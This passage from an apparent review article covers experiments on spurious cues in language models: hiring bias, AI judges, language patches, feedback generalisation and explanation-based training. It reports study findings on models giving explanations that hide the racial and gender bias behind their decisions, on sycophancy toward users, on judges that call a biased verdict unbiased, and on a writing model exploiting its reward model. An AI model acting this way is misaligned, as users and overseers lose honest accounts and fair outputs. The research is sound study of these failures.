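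Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also found none in the explanations for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that experience in government was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave as one reason that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

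Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to edit the model's activations. Using the short scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, they averaged the activations at each layer for two groups, such as white and Black candidates. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gives a direction u that represents race. During use, they replaced each activation v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The edit puts every candidate at the same neutral point for race, and a second direction does the same for gender. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5, even with company descriptions and college names.

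The edit requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to the open models. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In one realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed something else about that model's decisions too.

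### Equal treatment can still differ from a blind decision

A small gap between groups does not prove that a model has ignored race or gender. Suppose a model's log-odds of saying "yes" are 0 when the prompt omits the applicant's gender, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If an instruction raises the log-odds for both to 3, the gap disappears, but both are now further from the log-odds without gender information. A high correlation with the original decisions would not rule this out, because adding the same amount to all the log-odds leaves the correlation unchanged.

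Christian and Mazor (2026) found a similar pattern in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and compared each model's answer with its answer to a version that did not mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in log-odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
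|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but they all moved the models' answers further from those given without the personal details. The instruction that most directly asked the models to imagine not knowing these details did worst. Even when the conversation included a version without the details, the models could not answer as though they had seen only that version. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the details.

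Instructions against sycophancy could also overcorrect. Christian and Mazor described 60 disputes to models and varied which side the user was on. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 higher in log-odds when the position was the user's. When told not to be sycophantic, the model was instead biased against the user by 5.94. Qwen2.5-7B remained strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction.

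Giving the models a blind answer worked much better. The models had a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which has not seen the cue. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly edited prompt, the models usually adopted it, and the significant differences between demographic groups disappeared. In the disputes, some sycophancy remained because the models were more likely to accept a blind answer that favoured the user. The models also seldom used the tool on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases, and a third of those calls still contained gendered pronouns.

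### Telling AI judges what to ignore

Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that early judges often favoured the answer they saw first and could also prefer longer answers that were no better. Instructions are still a standard remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling judges to ignore the order of the answers and penalise unnecessary length.

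Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of warning on three recent models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Each warning named one cue and described how it might mislead the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts without and with the warning. For order, it instead shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
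|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations and authority | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 → 96.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 95.8 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Order | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

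The warning helped a lot with fake authority but made almost no difference with length or formatting. Two of the judges had little room to improve on length, but Gemma 4 had plenty and still got slightly worse. A fake citation may be easier to discount because it is a separate phrase, while length and formatting are properties of the whole answer.

Yin and colleagues also asked each judge to review its first verdict for influence from the named cue, then decide again. This raised Gemma 4's accuracy on length to 91.6%, so it could correct for length when it had a verdict to examine. For fake authority, however, the review worked less well than the advance warning. It corrected 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, the judge recognised during the review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict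 was unbiased.

In the tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the cue appeared in every wrong answer and no right answer. A judge could therefore score well by penalising every answer with citations, which would be a poor rule in ordinary use.

### When a judge ignores too much

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) looked for this kind of side effect. They asked models to compare two answers with the same content, one of which had added citations, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. The researchers then wrote a series of increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and judge the substance.

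The test of these instructions used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the answer without citations in 91 of these pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose that answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both judged the rest to be ties. The strictest instruction, which required a tie unless the answers clearly differed in substance, reduced these figures to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's to 2%. Under that instruction, the models no longer favoured citations, but they also rarely rewarded better evidence.

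The models could still recognise plain mistakes. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, accuracy stayed at 93% or more in the reported tests, so a developer who checked only such pairs would miss the problem. The strictest instruction was a deliberate stress test, but Claude and DeepSeek had already become somewhat worse at telling good answers from weaker ones under the next strictest instruction.

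Removing the citations before judging avoided most of this loss. A model first rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, reasoning and evidence, without the citation formatting. The three judges then chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time. This cost more than five times as much as a single judgement. The records also included notes on missing evidence, so the rewriting step did part of the judging. An instruction that specifies when citations matter might also keep the useful information. The next section covers corrections with such conditions.

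### Do newer models comply better?

Newer models are less prone to some cues even without an instruction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of matching candidate profiles without any anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with typically white names 2.12 points more often. The later models either had no significant racial gap or favoured typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. However, the prompts had no company description or top-10% rule, so they did not test the conditions under which the gaps returned in Karvonen and Marks's study.

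Results for AI judges are also mixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no preference for the first of two identical answers. But four of the five strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The three judges that Yin and colleagues tested still changed their verdicts on 13% to 20% of ordinary pairs when the order of the answers changed, and a warning about order helped only two of them.

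Other 2026 experiments found partial compliance or none:

- *CounterCount* (2026) reports that telling models to count only what they saw raised their average accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored 97.8%.
- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help. It increased the effect of that context on two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.
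- In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the way a tool was described influenced models' reports about themselves, and telling them to treat the wording as cosmetic did not remove the effect.

These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show a trend in compliance across model generations. GPT-5.5 followed the strict instruction about citations, but overcorrected so much that it could hardly distinguish the better answers. Newer models may therefore follow instructions more literally without being better at discounting a cue by the right amount.

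### Irrelevant prompts and direct commands

Other text in a prompt can also compete with an instruction, as the company descriptions did. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found that apparently irrelevant text can sometimes steer a model more strongly than a direct command. They had a language model write 24 prompts about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. They tested the rest, kept the five that came closest to producing the desired behaviour, and had the language model write variations on them. After three rounds, they used separate questions to choose the best prompt.

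One goal was to make a model choose option A whatever the question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model did so in three multiple-choice question sets, after the command "Always pick the first answer" and after the best indirect prompt.

| Model | GPQA, command | GPQA, indirect | OpenBookQA, command | OpenBookQA, indirect | MMLU-Pro, command | MMLU-Pro, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
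| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1 | 68.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 28.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 35.2 | 81.5 | 51.5 | 70.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 71.1 | 69.7 | 24.4 | 73.7 | 35.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.0 | 99.0 |

The indirect prompt did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the test favoured indirect prompts, because the researchers searched through dozens of them and used only one fixed command. A similar search might have found a stronger command. The indirect prompts for this goal were also partly related to it, since they drew on the theme of being first.

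Direct commands did much better on some other goals. They got Qwen3.5-27B to answer maths questions with a prime number 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the indirect prompt. When the goal was a number below 10, the figures were 78.0% and 18.3%. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models. In a separate test, prompts that improved one model's accuracy on a set of questions generally worked poorly with other models or other kinds of question. If some irrelevant text overrides an instruction in one model, a developer therefore cannot assume it will do so in another.

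## How many examples is a written correction worth?

A written correction such as "if food is described as off, then food is bad" could replace many labelled examples, because it covers every review that meets its condition, whereas the model must generalize from a labelled example to similar reviews. This requires the model to identify correctly which reviews meet the condition.

### Language patches

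The most direct comparison is now a historical one, on a model far smaller than current ones. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote each correction as a *patch* of the form "if c, then q". They added two components to a trained classifier f, which gives the probability that a review is positive:

- The *gate* g(x, c) estimates the probability that condition c is true of review x.
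- The *interpreter* I(x, q) reads the review together with the consequence q and gives a new probability that the review is positive.

The patched model blends the interpreter's answer with the original one:

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x).

Suppose a classifier that relies on the word "ambiance" gives "The ambiance was dismal and the fish was off" a 0.95 probability of being positive. With the patch about food that is off, the gate might give 0.9 and the interpreter 0.1. The blend is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185, so the answer changes to negative. For "We took the day off and loved the ambiance", the gate should be close to zero. If the gate gives 0.05, the interpreter 0.3 and the classifier 0.95 again, the blend is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92, and the answer stays positive.

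The patch does not change f, which still relies on the cue. A review that described a dismal ambiance and stale bread would still be classified as positive until someone wrote another patch.

Some patches name the label directly, such as "if review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and need no interpreter. When there are several patches, the model uses only the one with the highest gate value.

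The gate and interpreter first had to learn how to use patches. Murty and colleagues trained them on short synthetic reviews designed to block two shortcuts. A model might ignore the patch and learn which adjectives are positive, so they used invented words such as "wug", which meant "good" in one example and "bad" in another, and gave the meaning only in the patch. A model might also ignore the review and answer "positive" whenever the patch contained "good", so they made sure the patch's consequence alone did not predict the label. In tests where the patch supplied essential information, accuracy was 70.6% with the invented words in training and 55.6% without them. The model therefore learned to use written corrections from data much like counterexamples, in which the shortcuts fail.

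### Patches against labelled examples

Murty and colleagues tested patches on restaurant and other reviews that mention stars, and on reviews with slang such as "bomb" and "dope". A control set used the same slang words in their ordinary senses, as in a sentence about police finding a bomb at a restaurant. The table gives accuracy (%), except in the last column, which gives the control set score.

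| | Star reviews | Slang reviews | Ordinary senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.1 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Search-and-replace rules | 92.7 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Patch pasted into the prompt | 90.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| Patch with gate and interpreter | 94.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |

Pasting the patch into the prompt did worse than having no patch. In a separate test where the patches' conditions were false, pasting them changed 36% of the model's answers, while the gated patches changed none. The model tended to copy the label named in the patch, whether or not the patch applied.

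The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on up to 128 labelled examples to see how many it took to match the patches. On star reviews, matching one or two patches (the paper gives both counts) took more than 100 examples. Matching seven patches also took more than 100 on a test of whether two people in a text are married, where the patches had raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. On slang reviews, 16 examples were enough, but performance on the control set fell as the number of examples grew. A model can fit reviews that praise food as "the bomb" by treating "bomb" as positive everywhere.

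The exchange rate of 100 examples for star reviews describes a small improvement, since the patches raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, or about 44 of 3,172 reviews. Those examples were also ordinary ones from the same set of reviews. Fine-tuning might have preserved accuracy on the control set if the slang examples had included a few literal uses of "bomb", but Murty and colleagues did not test this. A patch's value also depends on the other patches used with it. Six of the seven marriage patches lowered the score when used alone, because the gate applied them too readily. Together they raised it, because the gate was better at ranking patches than at deciding whether a single patch applied.

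Writing a patch also takes more work than typing a sentence. The researchers inspected 10 to 20 errors on each set of reviews to decide what to write, and they had already written templates for the kinds of patches they expected to need. They expect patches of a kind the templates don't cover, such as ones that require counting, to work poorly. Writing the templates takes the same effort however many patches follow, so the method is most useful to a developer who plans many similar corrections.

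An older estimate supports this. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared fine-tuning with and without a prompt that describes the task, and found that models without the prompt needed, on average, hundreds more examples to reach the same accuracy. That figure is for prompts that describe a whole task, though, and a correction usually concerns a small part of one.

### One comment for each answer

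A developer can also turn feedback into training data, so that the model no longer needs the feedback when it answers. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A person read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming. A language model wrote five revisions based on that comment and chose the one that best addressed it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

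Human judges preferred the model's summary to a human-written one 31.3% of the time after it was trained on 5,000 revisions, 28.9% after training on 5,000 human-written summaries, and 27.3% after training on the uncorrected first drafts. The standard errors were 1.7 points, so the advantage of training on revisions over training on human-written summaries could be due to chance. With only 100 comments, training on the revisions did no better than training on the first drafts.

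Seeing the comment raised the share of revisions that fixed the main shortcoming from 30.8% to 49.6%. Choosing the best of five revisions made with the comment raised it to 57.4%. Smaller models of that period could hardly use feedback. When told to remove particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right text 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time.

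In this method, each comment yields one training example. A comment that a summary omits the writer's age is used to correct that summary, and the model has to infer any general lesson from thousands of such revisions. Written comments therefore reduce the number of examples needed by much less than they could.

### Feedback that spreads too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) started from general feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They found that models often *overgeneralize* such feedback, applying it where it isn't relevant. For example, the model might also drop emojis from messages to friends.

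Their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to expand one sentence into a dataset with three kinds of prompt. For feedback that asks for code without explanation in answers to specific Python questions, they include:

- prompts where the feedback applies, such as a request for a queue class in Python
- near misses, such as a question about good C++ libraries
- unrelated prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution

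For prompts where the feedback applies, the model writes an ordinary reply and then revises it to follow the feedback. For the rest, it writes only an ordinary reply. The training loss is

L = L_DPO(applies) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near misses).

The first term, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer the revised reply to the ordinary one. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its ordinary replies. Like the literal bombs in the slang test, near misses resemble the intended cases but call for different behaviour.

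Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table's first column shows how much the model improved at following the feedback where it applied (maximum 1). The second shows how much replies changed where the feedback didn't apply (ideally 0).

| | Where feedback applies | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
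| Fine-tuning on revised replies | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning on revised replies and ordinary replies elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompts already told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. Asking it to reason about relevance first halved the unwanted change, but also removed much of the wanted change. C3PO kept most of the wanted change with far less of the unwanted change. The user wrote only one sentence, but C3PO used 960 near-miss prompts and 960 unrelated prompts for each piece of feedback, so machine-made examples did much to teach the model where the feedback doesn't apply.

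### Why sentences and examples fail in different directions

A written instruction describes the wanted behaviour but often doesn't specify when it applies. A person told to "keep it short" after sending a long work email will probably not shorten their condolence messages too. A model with the same instruction in its prompt has to infer whether it applies to each new request, and the instruction gives it a reason to change its answer every time.

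A set of examples shows the behaviour only in the cases it contains, so the model has to infer what they have in common and may learn something narrower than the developer intended. The models that Joshi and He trained on inserted words did badly on negations, and most of the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues tested lost its effect when the cue moved to the end of the prompt. Training can also generalise in the wrong direction if the examples share a surface feature, as the slang reviews did.

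Turning a written correction into training examples does not by itself limit where the model applies it. If every training prompt calls for the correction, the model gets no training signal to leave other answers unchanged. Preference training without the two restraining terms changed unrelated replies even more than putting the feedback in the prompt did.

### Current models still misjudge scope

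Models have improved greatly since those experiments, but *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, still apply written preferences too widely. Each of its 1,227 tests gave a model the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for applying the preference. In one test, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but has only enough credit for the self-serve urn in the second. In the second situation, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

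The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and gave a suitable answer to both in only 4% to 18%. They did better when choosing among four ready-made replies, with both choices right in 24% to 66% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which included the point that a preference can be true without being applicable, reduced Claude Opus 5's wrong use of preferences in the multiple-choice version from 11.5% to 3.6%, but the models still overused preferences when writing their own answers. The test is harder than following a patch in one respect, because the preferences do not include the conditions under which they apply.

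Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated the cause of over-personalization in open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. When asked only whether each preference applied, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the irrelevant ones on one benchmark. When asked to write an answer, it used those preferences heavily, and its replies scored 9.4 out of 10 for leakage. Simple classifiers could still read the correct decision from the models' internal activations.

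To find out what had changed, the researchers computed a decision score for each preference:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress).

Telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised these scores even before it began writing. The model still ranked relevant preferences above irrelevant ones about as well as before, but the scores had all shifted towards "apply". Subtracting a constant, estimated on separate data, reduced leakage while largely preserving the use of relevant preferences. For example, if the shift is 1.5, subtracting it lowers an irrelevant preference's score from 0.8 to −0.7 and a relevant one's from 4 to 2.5, so the model suppresses the first and applies the second.

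This may help explain why a separate gate worked well for Murty and colleagues, since it checks the condition without also having to produce the answer. Making the decision explicit within a single reply is a partial substitute. It cut Gemma's leakage from 9.4 to 1.8, but also lowered its score for using relevant preferences from 8.2 to 6.8. The reasoning step that Stephan and colleagues tried had a similar drawback.

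Models can also apply written preferences too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models extend a stated preference to new cases where the same reason applies. They often failed to, although reminding them of the user's preferences helped. A model can therefore take a preference too literally and still apply it in the wrong circumstances.

### Learning from comments by users and experts

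Users often complain about a model's replies in ordinary conversation, which gives developers a cheap source of corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of these complaints improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new replies, one based on the request and the complaint and the other on the request alone, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set.

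On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it gave worse scores in all four. In the largest drop, a model scored 31.8 instead of 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training on complaints teaches a model to look for unstated wishes. If so, this is another case of overgeneralized feedback, because complaints about vague requests changed how the model handles precise ones.

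*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) disputes the view that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in strong answers to difficult questions and asked two models to revise the answers, with or without a short simulated user comment. They also used complaints from real conversations. The table shows the percentage of revisions that fixed the problem.

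| | No comment | With comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26 | 53 |

Comments that explained the fix helped most. For Qwen3-8B, they added about 32 points on planted errors, compared with 17 for comments that only identified the problem and 10 for comments that only said the answer was wrong. The stronger model gained 9, 6 and 3 points, respectively.

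Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because they relied on AI judges. They selected cases in which only the revision written with the comment had fixed the error. When a stronger Gemini model judged Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the fixed answer in only 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. It often chose answers that had better style but still contained the mistake.

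The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. For real complaints, an AI model judged whether each revision did what the user had asked. This test favours revisions written with access to the complaint, and the AI's judgements agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The study also involved no training, so it shows that a comment helps a model fix the answer it is revising, but not whether the model would avoid the mistake next time.

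*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides better evidence on training. In place of a human expert, the researchers used a stronger Claude model, which commented in detail on short stories or research plans and then scored them. A smaller model learned to imitate these judgements and served as the reward model. Every few hundred training steps, the stand-in expert commented on the writing model's latest outputs and the researchers updated the reward model.

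For research plans, this method matched the full improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, using a tenth as many expert judgements. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with as few as a twentieth of the judgements, and all of it with a third. Part of the saving comes from having a reward model at all, so comparing kinds of feedback is more informative. On stories, a reward model that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. One that learned only from scores had several times as much data, but the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of each update, and the expert's ratings fell.

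*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that adding feedback in words made reinforcement learning about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as it was with scores alone. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a model's comments may be more consistent than a person's. Their smallest fine-tuning runs also began with 3,000 expert comments. The comments reduced the data needed because each conveyed a lot about one output, whereas a patch saves effort by covering many cases with one sentence.

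## Can words used during training decide which feature a model learns?

A language patch has to be present whenever the model answers, but words can also be used only during training. The labels on the eight restaurant reviews could not show whether the model should rely on the diner's opinion or the mention of ambiance, but a written reason beside each label could. To produce "positive, because the pasta was superb", a model has to work out what the diner liked, and it can then use that information to predict the label.

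During training, developers can also tell the model to follow the unwanted cue, so that it learns to do so only when asked. The next section covers another use of words, training on documents about a model's principles.

### Agents that learn to name a feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning to pick the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. In training, the odd object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The fourth had no unique feature.

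Some agents learned from reward alone. Others also learned to predict short sentences that mentioned only one of the three features. The sentences described the object in front of the agent or, after a choice, explained why that choice was right or wrong. The agents started with no knowledge of language, and nothing told them to use the sentences when choosing.

The table shows the percentage of the time agents chose each object in the test. The second row combines results from three groups of agents, each trained on sentences about the feature named at the top of its column.

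| | Unique colour | Unique shape | Unique texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 55.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| Reward and sentences about this feature | 95.5 | 87.5 | 86.2 |

Agents trained without sentences preferred colour, the easiest feature to learn. When the training included sentences that named a feature, agents followed that feature more than 85% of the time. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the gaps of 40 to 71 points are far larger than the variation between runs. Every group received the same rewards, so the sentences must have caused the difference. By the same logic, sentences about an unwanted cue would teach an agent to follow it.

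The sentences could separate the features because they carried information that the rewards did not. The odd object was always unique in all three ways, but colours and shapes appeared in many combinations. If one episode has a red triangle and another has a blue one, an agent can't use colour to predict the word "triangle", so it has to learn to recognise shape.

Lampinen and colleagues also compared predicting explanations with receiving them as input, using an ordinary version of the task in which the odd object was unique in only one way. Agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents without explanations. Receiving explanations as input did not help. Agents that did both performed worse than agents that only predicted explanations, presumably because they could copy the explanation they were given without learning anything about the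 objects. Predicting random, irrelevant explanations did not help either, so the extra prediction task was not enough by itself.

### Fine-tuning on written reasons

A program generated the sentences in that experiment, so the right feature was always known. For ordinary text, people usually have to write the explanations. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used four datasets that already included explanations. The tasks were to judge whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE) and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC).

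For each task, the researchers chose 1,000 training examples in which a cue matched the label perfectly. The cues included the length of the text, a first verb in the present tense and a plural first noun. Another cue, which a person would struggle to notice, was whether the text belonged to a cluster that a program had computed from numerical representations of the texts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to give either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. In the test data, the cue and the label were not linked.

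The table shows test accuracy (%). The last two columns are averages over the cues.

| | No cue, label only | No cue, explanation first | Cue, label only | Cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Explanations helped most on CREAK and e-SNLI, where ordinary fine-tuning had made the model rely heavily on the cues. The correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.54 to 0.23 on CREAK and from 0.49 to 0.18 on e-SNLI, so the model still used the cues somewhat. Explanations barely helped when length was the cue for offensive posts. Accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the correlation with length stayed at 0.67.

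A perfect cue is also an extreme case. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI and found that explanations improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. In balanced data, that means the cue agrees with the label in at least 90% of examples. Many natural cues are weaker, including the structured formatting in Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference data. Without a cue, writing explanations lowered accuracy more in smaller models, by an average of 13.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.75 points for the largest.

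To test how much the content of the explanations mattered, Ludan and colleagues gave each CREAK and e-SNLI training example an explanation from another example with the same label. These mismatched explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the correct ones, so about a quarter of the benefit did not depend on the explanation matching the example. The researchers suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the model from the cue.

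Explanations written by a model worked almost as well as human ones. GPT-3 used ten human-written examples and the correct labels to explain the remaining training examples. Fine-tuning on its explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. A developer with reliable labels can therefore produce this kind of training data with little human writing.

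### Explanations after the answer and in the prompt

The models in that study also wrote an explanation before each test answer, so some of the benefit may have come from that extra reasoning. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, instead fine-tuned models to give the label first and then the reason, as in "No it is neutral because...". A reason that comes after the label can't change it, so any improvement has to come from training.

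Learning to explain raised the accuracy of T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 79.3% to 88.3% on the inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' editors had rewritten. The larger T0 improved only from 77.2% to 78.3%. Results were mixed on HANS, a test designed to detect models that treat overlapping words as a sign of entailment. T5's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 30.3% on one of the test's three parts and from 38.6% to 17.1% on another, while T0's rose from 20.5% to 37.9% and from 24.3% to 53.9% on the same two parts. Learning to explain may have weakened some cues and strengthened others, depending on the model.

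Kavumba and colleagues also ran a hypothesis-only test, which withholds the premise so that a model can beat chance only by using cues. The label-only model scored 63.7%, and the model trained with explanations scored 33.1%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that explanations stop the model from learning the shortcut. But when they replaced the explanations with random words, accuracy fell to zero, well below chance, so a target that the model can't predict may disrupt its labels too. A model often can't predict the explanation without the premise, which could account for part of the 33.1% score.

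Explanations can also go into the prompt without any training. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight solved examples before each question. Most of the test sets were designed to defeat shortcuts. Adding human explanations to the examples raised average accuracy for two models and lowered it for three. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing two or three human ones raised accuracy for all five models, by 3.3 to 7.3 points. Explanations it wrote without seeing any lowered accuracy for four of the five. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may depend less on such differences in the explanations. These explanations don't change what the model has learned, so they have to be in every prompt.

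### Asking for the cue during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then omit it when they use the model. If the instruction already makes the model behave as it does in the training data, training puts little pressure on the model to adopt that behaviour more generally.

Wichers and colleagues tested this with the ambiance cue by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. For training, they kept only reviews that mentioned ambiance and had a rating of 3 or 4, or did not mention it and had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, such as "food, service", which made the cue easier to learn. One inoculation prompt was, "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The test reviews reversed the pattern, and the test prompts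 omitted the inoculation sentence. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each rating and averaged the results over at least ten training runs.

The best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model lost from training on biased reviews. The inoculated model was also much more accurate than the original Llama, so it had learned something useful about rating reviews from data that contained no counterexamples to the cue.

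For comparison, Wichers and colleagues trained a model without inoculation and, only at test time, told it that a review could have any rating from 0 to 4 regardless of its category. This was the best of several instructions they tried, but it made only a small difference, and even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better. Adding the same instruction at test time slightly improved most of the inoculated models.

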